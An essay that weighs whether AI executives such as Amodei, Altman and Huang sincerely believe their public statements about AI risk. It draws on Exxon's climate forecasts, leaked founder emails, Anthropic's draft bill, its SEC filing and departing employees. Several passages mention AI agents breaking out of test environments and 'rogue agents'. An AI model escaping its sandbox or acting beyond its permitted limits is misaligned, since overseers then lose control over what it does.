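The oil company Exxon is the best-known example of private records contradicting a company's public position. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) compared the global temperature forecasts that the company's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later observed.

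Between 63% and 83% of the warming forecasts by Exxon's scientists were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the forecasts of independent researchers. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72% on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast. The 1988 forecasts by NASA's James Hansen, which are among the most famous in climate science, scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. In public, however, the company stressed how uncertain climate models were.

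The study works because it compares dated numbers from inside the company with public statements from the same years. An AI equivalent would need similar numbers, such as a lab's internal estimates of how often its agents would break out of test environments, or of the chance that people would lose control of a future model. Researchers could check the first kind of estimate against events. They could check the second only if the catastrophe happened, but a gap between private estimates and public statements would be damaging whatever the true figure was. Examples would be if Nvidia's analysts had put the chance at 5% when Huang was saying 0%, or if Anthropic's had put it at one in a million when Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

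Even a gap like that wouldn't prove what a chief executive believed. Exxon's managers could have read their scientists' forecasts and sincerely disagreed with them, and an AI executive could do the same with a safety team's memo.

### What executives have said in private

No internal forecasts of this kind have come out of the AI companies, but other records have. Musk's second lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' early messages public. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Altman was using the argument about careful builders in private before he had an AI company to justify. But the email was also a pitch to Musk, who feared Google's AI and might fund an alternative.

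In private notes from 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether OpenAI should make a profit, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The question shows that money mattered to him, but not that he thought AI was safe, since a person can want to be rich and still be afraid of the product.

The most detailed private evidence is from Amodei's years at OpenAI. *The New Yorker*'s article of April 2026 drew on his notes from that time, which record his disputes with Altman over safety and the company's deal with Microsoft. Alexander, relying partly on the same article, describes a long struggle between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's commercial one, which Brockman usually won. Amodei's notes probably favor his side, but they at least suggest that, years before Anthropic existed, the quarrel was about safety.

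Other people's recollections also suggest that Amodei's fears were sincere. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by the technology news site The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach general intelligence, and that this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. GPT-3 came nowhere near that level, but someone who used such fears only to make money would not have let them delay the investment.

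The same article describes a closed meeting that Anthropic held with investors and advisers in early 2026. A director suggested an advertising campaign about the good that AI could do, for instance in drug discovery. Amodei immediately refused and said that this time the stakes were existential. Some investors have complained that he won't listen to them, and one said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These complaints are some evidence against the idea that his warnings are meant to please investors. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones.

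At the White House lunch in September, Amodei again kept to his position in private. When Huang and other executives questioned him about his warnings, he replied that it was important to be honest. Stan takes this from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on people familiar with the conversation, and The Next Web didn't verify it independently. The exchange is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, because he must have known that news of him backing down in front of so many rivals would leak. Huang, too, apparently made the same objections in private as in public. Their consistency makes deliberate deception by either man less likely, but motivated reasoning would also make them consistent.

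Anthropic's dealings with Congress are less consistent. In the autumn it gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill, which then leaked. According to Calvin, the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats a first draft as an opening request, so a weak one is a bad sign. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote publicly that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, but the draft Anthropic shared privately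 was more favorable to the company than what he later proposed in public.

Calvin also cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. When LeCun explained the rogue agents in much the same way, critics took it as a sign of his bias. Anthropic, too, seems less ready to treat accidents as warnings when it has to explain them to lawmakers.

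### The prospectus

A prospectus falls between public and private records, since anyone can read it but lawyers write it for investors. The State of AI, a website, argues that Anthropic risked little by warning of extinction until it had to put the warnings in a document for which it was legally liable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists both extinction and Amodei's reputation as risks.

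The risk section of Anthropic's SEC filing runs to 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*) and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Meta was a social network when it listed its shares in 2012, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose business doesn't threaten anyone's survival, recently used 50,400 words. Lawyers would have included extinction in Anthropic's filing to guard against lawsuits even if Amodei thought the idea absurd.

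Mowshowitz found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If Amodei's warnings were meant to excite investors, Anthropic should have repeated them prominently there. It apparently judged that investors would rather buy shares in a normal company. That is evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, but it is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic tells every audience the same thing.

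### People who gave up shares

Employees have made the clearest sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after it became public, so he did not lose the money. His refusal is still a costly signal because he expected to lose the money when he refused. He has since put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

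Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and Alexander thinks this probably cost him millions of dollars. Both men also gained something, since Kokotajlo now leads a non-profit that warns about AI and Coxon's post made him famous. But neither could have counted on fame when he resigned, and for most people a few million dollars is a lot to give up for it.

Their departures prove only their own fears, not those of the executives they left behind, but they do count against the theory that the warnings are a deliberate trick. Suppose that 100 people at a lab knew that its leaders privately laughed at the danger, and that each had an independent 2% chance of saying so publicly in a given year. The chance that at least one would speak up is about 87%. An insider who gave up shares to expose such a trick would be the critics' best witness, yet the people who have given something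 up to leave have said nearly the opposite. This argument doesn't count against motivated reasoning, because executives who had sincerely talked themselves into their views would have no secret for an insider to reveal.

Coxon's testimony carries more weight because he had come to disagree with the company's strategy. The State of AI reports that he joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and said after leaving that the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.
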